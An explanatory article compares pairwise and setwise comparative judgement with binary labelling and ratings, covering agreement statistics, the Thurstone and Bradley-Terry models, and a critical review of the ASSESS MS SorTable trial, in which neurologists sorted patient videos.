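# Comparative and setwise judgement versus binary labelling for building preference and quality scales

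## Four ways to ask for a judgement, and how comparisons become a scale

In comparative judgement, people say which of two or more items has more of some property, and a statistical model turns their answers into a score for each item. The method grew out of early experimental psychology, where researchers wanted to measure qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. Examiners now use it to mark essays, and AI developers use it to learn which of two answers people prefer. In the usual alternatives, an annotator, meaning anyone who supplies labels, judges one item at a time. In binary labelling, the annotator says whether the item has the property. In rating, the annotator scores the item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5.

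Advocates of comparison argue that people compare items more consistently, and often faster, than they label or rate them. But a single comparison can hold less information than a rating, and comparisons alone cannot show whether an item is good enough, however many are collected.

### One task in four formats

Software that rewrites text for language learners must identify the words its readers will find hard. Gooding, Kochmar and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative judgments are more consistent than binary classification for labelling word complexity*, studied two ways of having annotators identify these words. To illustrate all four formats with a small version of their task, suppose a reader has six words from a news story: *ameliorate*, *politicizing*, *warily*, *reluctant*, *situation* and *trip*.

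In binary labelling, a reader judges each word on its own as difficult or not. The answer holds at most one bit of information and records only whether the word passes the reader's own threshold for difficulty. A reader may label both *ameliorate* and *warily* as difficult, even if they find *ameliorate* much harder.

A rating from 1 to 5 can separate those two words, and it holds up to 2.3 bits of information, but the reader has to decide what a 3 means and apply that meaning consistently. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list the problems with this. Two annotators may give the same item different scores, and one annotator may score it differently on different days. Some people favour one part of the scale, often the middle. A scale with few steps can't represent an item that falls between two of them, and one with many steps can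 overwhelm the annotator.

In a pairwise comparison, the annotator judges whether *ameliorate* is harder than *warily*. The answer again yields one bit, or a little more if ties are allowed, but the annotator doesn't need their own standard of difficulty because the second word serves as one.

Setwise judgement asks an annotator to compare three or more items together. An annotator who orders six words chooses among 720 possible answers, so the order can hold about 9.5 bits. It also gives a result for each of the 15 pairs of words. These results are less useful than 15 separate comparisons because they come from one annotator in one sitting, and a single misplaced word can reverse five of them. Some setwise formats ask for less than a full order, such as best-worst scaling, which asks only for the highest and lowest items in a small set.

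Binary labels also contain comparative information. A reader who marks four of the six words as difficult has judged each of those four harder than each of the other two, which gives the order of eight of the fifteen pairs.

### Disagreement about where the line lies

Two readers may agree on how difficult each of the six words is and still label them differently. Both would rank the words in the order of the table, hardest first, but Reader A has a low threshold and calls the top four difficult, while Reader B has a high threshold and calls only the top two difficult.

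| Word, hardest first | Reader A: difficult? | Reader B: difficult? |
|---|---|---|
| ameliorate | yes | yes |
| politicizing | yes | yes |
| warily | yes | no |
| reluctant | yes | no |
| situation | no | no |
| trip | no | no |

The labels match on four words of six. Some matches would occur even if both readers handed out their labels at random, and Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two annotators, corrects for that:

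κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Reader A says yes to four sixths of the words and Reader B to two sixths. By chance they would both say yes 2/9 of the time and both say no another 2/9, so chance agreement is 4/9. Observed agreement is 6/9, which gives a kappa of (2/9) / (5/9) = 0.40. On the scale that Gooding and colleagues use, 0.21 to 0.40 is minimal agreement. Yet the correlation between the two readers' orders is 1, so they disagree only about what counts as "difficult".

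Binary labels can also hide disagreement about the order. Suppose Reader C draws the line where Reader A does, but reverses A's order within the four difficult words and within the two easy ones. Their labels are identical, so kappa is 1, but Spearman's correlation between their orders is only 0.37.

Differences in threshold can also be useful. Adding up the yes answers of Readers A and B sorts the words into three levels instead of two. With many readers whose thresholds differ, the share of yes answers becomes a scale. In the older data from which Gooding and colleagues took their sentences, 14 annotators had marked *politicizing* as difficult, 9 had marked *warily* and 2 had marked *trip*.

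Comparisons let judges rank items without deciding where the line lies. The software must still either replace *warily* or keep it, and knowing that the word is harder than *trip* and easier than *ameliorate* does not settle which. Even a set of six very easy words has a hardest member. Similarly, two examiners might rank a pile of scripts identically, yet one would pass twice as many. That disagreement matters to the candidates, and switching to comparisons would remove it from the data without resolving it. Getting a threshold from a comparative scale requires outside information, such as anchors, which are items with an agreed absolute score.

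### How researchers measure consistency

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. For more than two annotators, researchers average it over all pairs or use a version that covers all annotators at once. When one label is rare, kappa can be low even though annotators agree on most items. If two readers each mark five words in a hundred as difficult and have two in common, they agree on 94 words, but kappa is only 0.37.

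Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows any number of annotators and missing labels, and it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. When two annotators put every item into a category, alpha is nearly equal to kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to such measures, describes the two as equivalent in this case, but for Readers A and B alpha is 0.39 and kappa is 0.40. They differ because alpha pools both readers' labels to calculate chance disagreement and corrects for the small number of words.

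The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is meant for numerical scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest, usually the real differences between items, divided by the total variance. It has several versions, and the choice matters when one rater is harsher than another. If one reader rates the six words 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, and a second rates every word one point lower, the consistency version ignores the constant gap and gives 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error and gives 0.79. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when such a bias is present.

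Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation, computed on ranks instead of scores. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language models as judges, describes Kendall's tau as the number of pairs that two people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (if there are no ties). Both coefficients run from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

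Split-half reliability applies to a finished scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split the answers for each item, or for each set of items, into two halves. They compute a complete set of scores from each half and correlate the two sets, then repeat the process a hundred times and average the correlations. Each score in a half may rest on many answers, so reliability rises as answers accumulate. A scale can therefore reach a split-half reliability above 0.9 even when the people who gave the answers agree only loosely.

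These coefficients do not share a common unit. James warns that agreement scores are not always comparable across measures, and notes that the conventions for reading them also differ. Medical researchers often want an ICC above 0.75 before they call reliability strong, while kappa is interpreted using its own verbal bands. The meaning of a single coefficient also depends on the format of the labels. Suppose two readers order the six words identically except that they swap the top two. If we treat each rank position as a label, they match on four of the six words, as Readers A and B did with their yes-or-no labels. But with six possible positions, the probability of a chance match is only one in six, so kappa is 0.60 instead of 0.40. Spearman's coefficient for the same two orders is 0.94 and Kendall's is 0.87. A study that reported a kappa of 0.40 for binary labels and 0.60 for rankings might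 therefore have found no difference in raw agreement.

Consistency is also different from validity, which is whether the scale measures what it is supposed to measure. Teachers who all judged essays by neat handwriting would agree very well. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, criticise the argument by some advocates in education that comparative judgement is inherently valid because it distils the shared view of experts. Jones and Inglis (2023), who have run comparative judgement studies for years, largely agree with them in *The validity of comparative judgement* that the validity of any new method needs testing. In their own research group's work, when judges compared secondary pupils' mathematics work, the pupils' numeracy predicted the resulting scores but their writing skill did not. With primary pupils, both predicted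 the scores, so a scale of mathematical understanding had partly become a scale of writing, which no reliability coefficient would have shown.

### From wins to distances

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed a way to turn comparisons into a scale. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. He supposed that each look at a sample produces an impression of its excellence, that this impression varies around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. He then defined the scale so that the impressions of any one sample form a normal distribution, or bell curve.

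If the curves of two samples overlap a great deal, each will win often. If they lie far apart, one will win almost always. The share of wins therefore measures the distance between them. In its full form the law reads

distance = z × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here z is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the observed share of wins. The two σ's describe how much impressions of each sample vary, and r is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgement. The method depends on inconsistent answers, because if everybody always gave the same answer, the comparisons would yield an order but no distances.

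The full formula has more unknowns than anyone can solve for, since each pair might have its own r. Thurstone went through five cases with ever stronger assumptions. The last, Case V, takes r to be zero and all the σ's to be equal, and leaves

distance = √2 × z

with the common σ as the unit. Thurstone thought this good enough for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that nobody should assume equal σ's without an experimental test. He also saw a risk in pooling the answers of a group, which he considered safe only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the samples. Kelly and colleagues point out that Case V, with the most assumptions of the five, is the version that comparative judgement in education relies on.

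Most current work uses a close relative, the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If item A has the score a and item B the score b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) compares Thurstone's Case V model with the Bradley-Terry model. In both, the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Thurstone's model converts that difference to a probability using the cumulative normal curve, while Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, which has a similar shape and is easier to compute.

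Readers find *ameliorate* harder than *warily* in 75% of comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, and under Bradley-Terry the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. If readers also find *warily* harder than *situation* 75% of the time, that gap is ln 3 too, and the two gaps add up to 2 ln 3 = ln 9. The odds between *ameliorate* and *situation* are then 9 to 1, so the model predicts that readers will find *ameliorate* harder 90% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared those two words. Case V gives almost the same answer. A 75% rate corresponds to z = 0.67, two such steps make z = 1.35, and the prediction is 91%.

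Comparing *ameliorate* with *situation* directly would test the prediction. If *ameliorate* wins only 60% of the time, the three words do not fit on one line under this model, perhaps because different readers had different kinds of difficulty in mind. Six words have 15 pairs but only five independent score gaps, so many such checks are possible. Thurstone later called the law's unit of measurement "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but stressed that the law still allows formal checks of internal consistency.

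Real results never fit perfectly, so a computer looks for the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. The Elo system, best known from chess, updates such scores one result at a time. TrueSkill, a later system, also tracks how uncertain each score is. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to choices among more than two items.

Only differences between scores affect predictions, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no meaning until somebody assigns it one. An item that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because its odds of winning appear to be infinite. Shah and colleagues have to assume that all scores lie within a known range, because otherwise the worst possible error would be unbounded.

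### How many pairs a scale needs

A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, because each item can be paired with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Six words make 15 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. Kiritchenko and Mohammad call this growth the main drawback of pairwise comparison. Rating a thousand words five times each takes 5,000 answers, about a hundredth of the number needed to compare every pair once.

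Readers don't have to compare every pair, because the model can link two items through others that have been compared with both. But the pairs must form a connected network, in which a chain of comparisons leads from any item to any other. If readers compared the three hardest words only with each other and the three easiest only with each other, adding any number to all the scores in the second group would not change any prediction about the pairs they compared, so the data could not show how the two groups relate. The smallest connected design for n items has n − 1 pairs.

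Among designs that connect all the items, the accuracy of the scores depends on which pairs annotators compare. Shah and colleagues worked out how the total squared error of the scores grows with the number of items, for a given number of comparisons spread evenly over the chosen pairs. If annotators compare every pair, the error in the worst case grows with the square of the number of items, and no other design beats that rate. A star, in which one central item is compared with all the others, matches it. So does an expander, a type of sparse network in which each item has only a few partners but no large group is nearly cut off from the rest. In a chain, where each item is compared only with its two neighbours, the error grows at least with the cube. The same is true of two dense clusters joined by a single pair, because only that pair gives direct information about the distance between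 the clusters. For a project with a limited budget, this favours the sparse expander, which needs only a few comparisons per item, spread over the whole collection.

When annotators pick the best item from a small set, Shah and colleagues find that the error shrinks with the number of answers at the same rate as it does for pairs. The size of the set affects the error only by a constant factor, though that can still be enough to save money. People can keep only so many items in mind, and the paper cites advice to ask for preferences among no more than seven.

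### Whether people really compare better than they rate

Papers that use comparative judgement often trace its reliability back to Thurstone, but his 1927 paper on the law of comparative judgement does not test whether comparisons are more dependable than ratings. It presents a measurement model, derives equations for its five cases and explains how to weight them. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing machine-learning software for fairness, nonetheless says the law "established" that people judge more dependably when they compare two items than when they rate each one. Thurstone put the law to what he called a rather severe test in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, but the law he tested links the separation of two items to the probability that people tell them apart, and does not involve ratings.

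Kelly and colleagues found that writers throughout the literature on educational assessment state that people are much better at comparing than at judging in isolation. These writers rarely cite anyone except Thurstone or Donald Laming, a psychologist who held that all judgements are comparisons. Laming added that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal", but writers who quote him usually omit this. The older results also may not fully apply to long essays, because Thurstone worked with things one can take in almost at a glance. A judge comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on the kind of inner standard that comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

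*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments that test the claim, each with a hundred workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger value. To make the two groups comparable, they converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

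| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
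| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks. If people compared items by first scoring each one in their heads, direct comparison would be unlikely to produce fewer errors, because anyone who has two scores can work out which is higher. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do something else when they compare.

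The size of the advantage varies widely, however, and is largest for distances and circles. Many people have little sense of how many miles separate two cities, but can say which pair of cities is further apart. The gap is 2 percentage points for taglines and 5 for search results, the two tasks most like the quality judgements annotators usually make. These two tasks had no true answer, so "error" here means disagreement among the workers. The times in the table are for a whole task, and a worker who sees the items in pairs may have fewer answers to give, so the table does not show that one comparison takes less time than one score.

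Fewer errors per answer do not guarantee a better scale, since each comparison gives only one bit. The researchers therefore estimated the items' values for three of the tasks, each time from five randomly chosen workers who had scored the items or five who had compared them, using Thurstone's model for the comparisons. Comparisons put the items in an order closer to the true one in all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau. With comparisons, the squared error of the values was about half as large for the distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat smaller for the piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For the spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced the errors least, scoring had the slightly smaller squared error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was far smaller than the variation between draws of five workers.

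The theory in the same paper fits that pattern. When the pairs are spread evenly, the error of both methods depends in the same way on the number of items and the number of answers, apart from constant factors, so the better choice depends on how noisy a single answer is in each format. Shah and colleagues suggest first collecting a few answers in each format on items whose true values are known, then choosing comparison if its noise is low enough to make up for the information it leaves out. Annotators of word difficulty or essay quality have no true values to check against. None of the seven experiments included binary labels.

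## Neurologists sorting patient videos in sets of eight

Multiple sclerosis is a chronic disease of the central nervous system that can make a patient's movements shaky or clumsy. Its course is hard to predict, so neurologists try to track small changes in how well each patient moves. They commonly use the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS), in which the patient performs standard movements, such as stretching out an arm and then touching the nose, and the neurologist grades each symptom, usually from 0 to 4. *Autoencoder as a New Method for Maintaining Data Privacy While Analyzing Videos* defines a 0 for unsteady limbs as no unsteadiness, a 2 as tremor or clumsiness that is easy to see but interferes little with function, and a 4 as great difficulty with most functions. Neurologists often disagree about the grade, and with only five grades, a patient can get worse without the grade changing.

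ASSESS MS, a project of Microsoft Research, the drug company Novartis and several hospitals, aimed to measure movement with software instead. Patients performed a fixed set of movements in front of a camera that recorded depth as well as colour. *Usability and Acceptability of ASSESS MS* lists eleven movements, including drinking from a cup and hopping on one foot. To train a machine-learning model to score the videos, the team needed examples with dependable scores. *Setwise Comparison* (Sarkar, Morrison and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team tried to get those scores from neurologists, first with ratings, then with pairwise comparisons and finally with sets of eight videos.

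### From grades to pairs

Four clinicians first graded videos independently, explained their criteria to each other and agreed on grades for 100 "gold-standard" videos. Each clinician then graded several hundred videos alone, including some of the 100. Each grade took a median of 3.3 seconds, but the new grades matched the agreed ones only 23% to 69% of the time. Picking one of the five grades at random would produce a match 20% of the time.

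Exact matching is a harsh test because it penalises a 2 in place of a 3 as much as a 4 in place of a 0. Sarkar and colleagues report no intraclass correlation (ICC) for these grades, which rules out a direct comparison with the later results for pairs and sets.

The team next tried pairwise comparison. Eleven neurologists watched all 1,225 possible pairs from 50 videos and said which patient was more disabled or that the two were equal. The resulting scores had an ICC of 0.71. The neurologists could also distinguish at least one more level of ability within each EDSS grade. *Video-based paired-comparison ranking*, an early report from the project by Burggraaff, Dorn and colleagues, had found that neurologists who judged pairs again after a short interval were about 90% consistent.

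This consistency took the neurologists between 87 and 146 minutes for the 50 videos, whereas grading them at 3.3 seconds each would have taken under three minutes. Each video's score was also based on 49 comparisons by the same neurologist, while a grade is a single judgement. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more judging rather than the format, although repeated grading would not correct a neurologist who is always too strict.

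Sarkar and colleagues add that averaging across two raters raised the ICC to a median of 0.96. This looks too high. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k equally good raters from r, the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.71 and two raters, the formula gives a reliability of 1.42 / 1.71, or 0.83. With eleven raters it gives 7.81 / 8.10, or 0.96, so the published figure fits an average over all eleven neurologists much better than an average over two. For two raters to reach 0.96, one rater alone would need a reliability of about 0.92. This matters when planning a labelling project, since eleven neurologists cost much more than two.

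A collection of 300 videos has 44,850 pairs, and Sarkar and colleagues estimate that comparing them all would take one person over 37 hours. At the speeds of their eleven neurologists, it would take between 53 and 89 hours.

### How SorTable works

SorTable, the program the team built to reduce this work, shows a neurologist eight videos at a time as a row of small pictures on a large touchscreen. The neurologist drags the pictures into order from least to most disabled. Tapping a picture enlarges that video and its two neighbours side by side. The neurologist can also use two fingers to compare any two videos in the set. A blue mark on each picture fades as the neurologist touches it, which makes it harder to overlook a video. If two or more patients seem equally disabled, the neurologist stacks their videos, and the stack moves as one.

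The sets overlap, so the software can use the videos they share to infer the order of patients who never appeared together.

To choose the set size, the researchers had three neurologists from the project try the program. Sets of five seemed too easy and sets of ten were very tiring, and the neurologists thought seven was ideal. The researchers also ran simulations with the 50 videos that the eleven neurologists had already compared. They used part of the pairwise answers to represent a single neurologist, worked out how that neurologist would sort various sets, and checked how closely the resulting scores correlated with those from the full data. More overlap between sets linked them better but required more sets.

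Sets with a wide range of disability also worked better than sets of similar patients. In the trial sessions, neurologists found varied sets less tiring and finished them sooner, although the researchers had thought similar patients might be quicker to sort because neurologists could stack more of them. In the simulations, varied sets gave scores closer to those from the full data. The final design had eight videos per set, an overlap of three and a varied mix of patients. To build varied sets, the researchers needed a rough idea of each patient's severity beforehand, so the method still used a clinician's earlier ratings, but only for this step.

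When sets of eight overlap by three videos, each new set adds five. Eight sets are enough for 40 videos and 80 sets for 400, so the work grows in proportion to the collection. The simulations could not show whether people sort eight videos as reliably as they judge pairs, because the answers for each simulated set came from pairwise data.

### How TrueSkill turns orders into scores

To combine the sorted sets, SorTable uses TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft Research developed to rank players of online games. SorTable treats each set as an eight-player game in which a video beats every video whose patient the neurologist judged less disabled.

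Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* describes each player with two numbers, a mean μ (the best current estimate of the player's skill) and a spread σ (the uncertainty of that estimate). Like Thurstone's Case V, it assumes that each player's performances follow a bell curve centred on their skill, with the same width for everyone, and that the better performance wins. TrueSkill also handles draws and games with many players. Two performances that differ by less than a set margin count as a draw, which is how SorTable can use stacks.

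Every video starts with a mean of 25 and a spread of 25/3, or 8.33. The standard setting for β, the width of the bell curve for performance, is half the starting spread, or 4.17. Suppose a neurologist compares two new videos, A and B, and judges A more disabled. If draws are impossible, the update works as follows:

c = √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)

t = (μ_A − μ_B) / c

V = φ(t) / Φ(t) and W = V × (V + t)

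new μ_A = μ_A + (σ_A² / c) × V

new μ_B = μ_B − (σ_B² / c) × V

new σ² = σ² × (1 − (σ² / c²) × W), for each video

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. V is large when the result is surprising and close to zero when it is expected.

For the two new videos, c is 13.18 and t is 0, because their means are equal. V is then 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.798, and W is 0.637. Each mean moves by (69.4 / 13.18) × 0.798, or 4.2 points, so A rises to 29.2 and B falls to 20.8. Both spreads shrink from 8.33 to 7.2. (This leaves out a tiny increase in uncertainty that TrueSkill adds between games because players improve with practice, which a recorded patient does not do.)

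If A beats B a second time, A gains only another 1.8 points, because the model already gave A the better chance of winning. If B wins the second comparison instead, A loses 5.7 points and B gains 5.7, leaving B at 26.5 and A at 23.5. Each video has then won once, but B is ahead because its win was more recent. The order can affect the result because Herbrich and colleagues simplify the estimates after each comparison and start the next one from those simplified estimates.

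Ranking a set of eight gives TrueSkill much more information than comparing one pair. In an example by Microsoft Research, eight new players finish a game without ties. The winner's mean rises to 36.8 and the last player's falls to 13.2. The spread falls to 4.9 for the players in the middle and to 5.7 for the first and last. The winner's estimate is less certain than those in the middle because the result shows only that this player is better than seven others, not by how much.

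Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, TrueSkill gives a finite score even to a video that wins every comparison, because the starting estimate limits how far its score can rise. But a doctor can't work out a patient's EDSS grade from a score of 30 alone, so clinicians still have to grade a few of the videos to serve as anchors.

### The trial with eight neurologists

Sarkar and colleagues tested SorTable with eight neurologists from one hospital who had not worked on the project. The neurologists had 1 to 26 years of experience. Each judged the same 40 videos of the finger-to-nose movement twice, once in pairs and once in sets of eight, at least three days apart. The researchers varied which format came first. Both sessions used SorTable, with the set size reduced to two for the pairs.

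| | Pairs | Sets of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs or sets judged by each neurologist | 858 | 10 |
| Median time for one pair or set | 4.2 s | 127.8 s |
| Average total time | 77.9 min | 23.8 min |
| Range of total times | 52.8 to 95.8 min | 13.3 to 36.1 min |
| ICC across all eight neurologists | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Average correlation between two neurologists | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The slowest neurologist sorting sets finished sooner than the fastest one comparing pairs. The researchers had expected sets to give less consistent scores, and were surprised that they agreed better than scores from pairs.

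Despite the higher agreement, the scores were no closer to other measures of the disease. Scores from both formats correlated at 0.86 with the patients' ordinary grades for tremor and coordination. The correlation with a timed test in which patients place pegs in holes was 0.64 for sets and 0.66 for pairs. By these measures, the shorter method was about as valid as the longer one.

Some neurologists watched all the videos, then moved each one straight to its place, while others kept swapping neighbouring videos until the order looked right. Neither approach was clearly faster or more consistent. One neurologist made 153 moves over the ten sets and another made 323. Only 6 of the 80 sets had no stacks. A labelling tool that required a strict order of all eight videos would therefore have forced these neurologists to make many distinctions they did not think they could make.

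After each session, the neurologists filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task is. Sarkar and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats, overall or on any of its six scales. But a test with eight people can easily miss a real difference, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The neurologists were also rating a 24-minute sorting session and a 78-minute session of comparing pairs, so similar scores do not show that sorting is as easy per minute.

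Sarkar and colleagues suggest that a project that uses sets may need only one labeller. An ICC of 0.83 may be good enough for many purposes, but by the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the scores of two neurologists who each sort the sets would raise reliability to 0.91. Together they would spend about 48 minutes, much less than one neurologist spent on the pairs.

### Where the saved time came from

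Sorting a set of eight videos determines the order of 28 pairs, counting ties. The neurologists took a median of 127.8 seconds per set, or 4.6 seconds per pair, slightly more than the 4.2 seconds they needed to judge one pair directly. Sorting saved time because the ten sets covered at most 280 pairs, compared with 858 in the pairwise session.

The pairwise session included 858 comparisons, exactly 10% more than the 780 needed to compare every pair of the 40 videos once. Sarkar and colleagues do not explain the difference. The extra comparisons may be repeated pairs, perhaps included to check whether the neurologists gave the same answer twice.

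A fairer comparison would have used a sparse pairwise design, in which neurologists compare each video with only some of the others. At the average speed of the pairwise session, 5.4 seconds per pair including pauses, a neurologist could judge 280 pairs in about 25 minutes, almost the same time as the ten sets took. *Automation of clinical assessments via machine learning and paired comparisons* describes the ASSESS MS researchers' use of a version of TrueSkill to show neurologists only the most informative pairs, but the trial did not include that method.

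This omission also affects the forecast for larger collections. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that 400 videos would take about 100 hours in pairs and 3.5 hours in sets, and they expect the advantage to continue for thousands of videos. But the 100-hour estimate is for comparing every pair. *GitRanking* (2022), a study that ranked software topics, reports that TrueSkill needs around 12 comparisons to place a new item. Since each comparison involves two items, 400 videos would need 2,400 comparisons at that rate, or about 3.6 hours at the neurologists' average speed. The time required would grow in proportion to the number of videos, as it does with sets.

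The figure of 12 is optimistic, though. Microsoft Research gives minimums of 12 for games between two players and 3 for games between eight, and warns that the real number can be up to three times higher. The videos in the trial appeared in only two sets each on average, which is below the minimum, and the neurologists' scores still agreed well. Sparse pairs might also work with fewer than 12 comparisons per video. On the other hand, 858 pairs produced an ICC of only 0.70, and a third as many might produce a lower one, since each score would rest on less evidence. Sets would then beat sparse pairs on consistency by more than they beat the complete comparison. Only a trial of the two designs could show whether sparse pairs would be less consistent.

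With other material, sorting can make each comparison much faster. In *Beyond Comparing Image Pairs*, Liang and Grauman (2014) used sets to train software that ranks photographs by a visible property, such as how open a landscape looks or how much a person is smiling. Annotators saw four images and clicked on those that showed the property most. Those images disappeared, and the annotators repeated the step until none were left. Ordering four images took 3.72 seconds on average, and judging two separate pairs took 3.57. Since four images form six pairs, sorting took about a third of the time that six separate comparisons would have taken.

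Sorting in sets did not save the neurologists time per comparison, perhaps because a video has to play while a photograph can be understood at a glance. They also sorted eight items at a time rather than four, which gave them more to remember. A project team therefore has to time sets on its own material to find out whether they save time.

Liang and Grauman also studied which images to put together. Their software selected images that it could not yet rank reliably, because an annotator's answers about those would improve its rankings the most. But such images often look nearly alike to people too, so the researchers grouped the images by appearance and required every image in a set to come from a different group. This method did best on 17 of 27 properties and about as well as the best alternative on the others. The neurologists in ASSESS MS also saw a benefit in varied sets, which they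 found less tiring.

In an experiment with paid online workers, Liang and Grauman's method needed 39% fewer annotations than random image selection to reach the same accuracy. Both methods used sets of four, so the 39% measures the benefit of choosing images carefully and does not show that sets are better than pairs. The new method also outperformed one that chose pairs, given the same annotation time. But unlike the pairwise method, it required varied images, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the selection.

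### Whether sets made the neurologists agree more

A neurologist who judges 858 pairs over 78 minutes may get tired or bored and answer carelessly. Sorting takes less time and lets the neurologist see a range of patients before deciding where each belongs. It also prevents circular judgements within a set, such as placing A above B, B above C and C above A, which can happen in separate comparisons. Any of these differences could make the scores from sets more consistent, but the trial was not designed to separate their effects.

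A less welcome explanation is the composition of the sets. Neurologists compared every video with every other in the pairwise session, but in the sorting session they compared each video only with the few that shared a set with it, so its score depended partly on which videos those were. Suppose a patient of average disability appears with seven patients who are all more disabled. Every careful neurologist will put that patient at the bottom, and in the example from Microsoft Research, a new player who finishes last of eight drops from 25 to 13.2. The varied mix of patients makes such an extreme set unlikely, but smaller imbalances remain, and two appearances per video may not be enough to even them out.

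If all eight neurologists sorted the same ten sets, these accidents would push a video's score in the same direction for everyone, and the shared error would inflate the ICC. The order in which TrueSkill processed the sets could have a similar effect, since later results can count for more. Sarkar and colleagues state that everyone judged the same videos, but not whether everyone saw them in the same sets. If the videos were divided differently for each neurologist, the accidents would instead lower the agreement, making the ICC of 0.83 more impressive. Dividing the videos at random separately for each neurologist, and reporting this, would remove the doubt.

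The p-value for the difference in agreement also probably makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. The researchers correlated the scores of every pair of neurologists, which gave 28 correlations for each format, and compared the averages of 0.77 and 0.85 with an unpaired t-test (p = 0.0005). That test assumes that all 56 correlations are independent, but the same eight neurologists produced both sets. Within each set, each neurologist's scores enter into seven correlations, so one unusual neurologist could lower all seven.

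The ICCs of 0.70 and 0.83 are not affected by this mistake, but the researchers give no margin of error for them, and other results from the project suggest it could be wide. When ASSESS MS researchers tested pairwise comparison at two hospitals, with different neurologists and videos, the ICC was 0.89 at one and 0.71 at the other. That gap is larger than the one between pairs and sets in the trial, although the trial's comparison is better controlled because the same people judged the same videos in both formats. The trial makes it unlikely that sorting is much less consistent than comparing every pair, but it is weaker evidence that sorting is more consistent.

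The trial also left out ratings. The only evidence that the neurologists judged more consistently with comparisons than with grades comes from the project's earlier work, where the people, the videos and the measure of agreement all differed.

### Later uses

A 2019 article in *Disability and Rehabilitation* presents results for eight neurologists and 40 videos. Sarkar, in *Publications & related shenanigans*, describes it as a write-up of the 2016 paper for a medical audience, so it is not a second trial. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between judging patient videos in pairs and judging them in sets. ASSESS MS did not use comparisons in all its later work. For *Autoencoder as a New Method for Maintaining Data Privacy While Analyzing Videos*, which tested whether disguised videos remain readable, ten neurologists graded each video on the usual scale from 0 to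 4.

Several recent projects combine pairwise comparisons with a rating system from games, as ASSESS MS did before SorTable. *UrbanAlign* (2026) feeds pairwise votes on images into TrueSkill, with the same starting values. *ProSkill* (2026) scores how skilfully people perform tasks on video. It arranges the comparisons as a Swiss tournament, a chess format in which every competitor plays a limited number of rounds, and calculates the scores with a version of Elo. The SorTable trial did not include a sparse pairwise design of this kind.

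*RecruitView* (2025), a paper on a collection of videos for judging personality and interview performance, compares TrueSkill with four other ways of turning pairwise judgements into scores. It checks each method against the average of the other four, which can show whether a method disagrees with the rest but not whether its scores are right.

K-Sort Arena also uses sets, in which people rank the outputs of several AI systems together. Sarkar also co-authored a study with Gooding and colleagues in which readers judged the difficulty of words by comparing them.

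## Thirty readers labelling difficult words

The neurologists in the SorTable trial made comparisons in both formats, so the trial could not show whether people compare more consistently than they label. Gooding and colleagues tested this with words instead of videos. Thirty readers marked difficult words in some sentences and ranked words by difficulty in others, and they agreed with each other much more when they ranked. But the researchers had chosen words of clearly different difficulty for the ranking task, which may explain much of the result.

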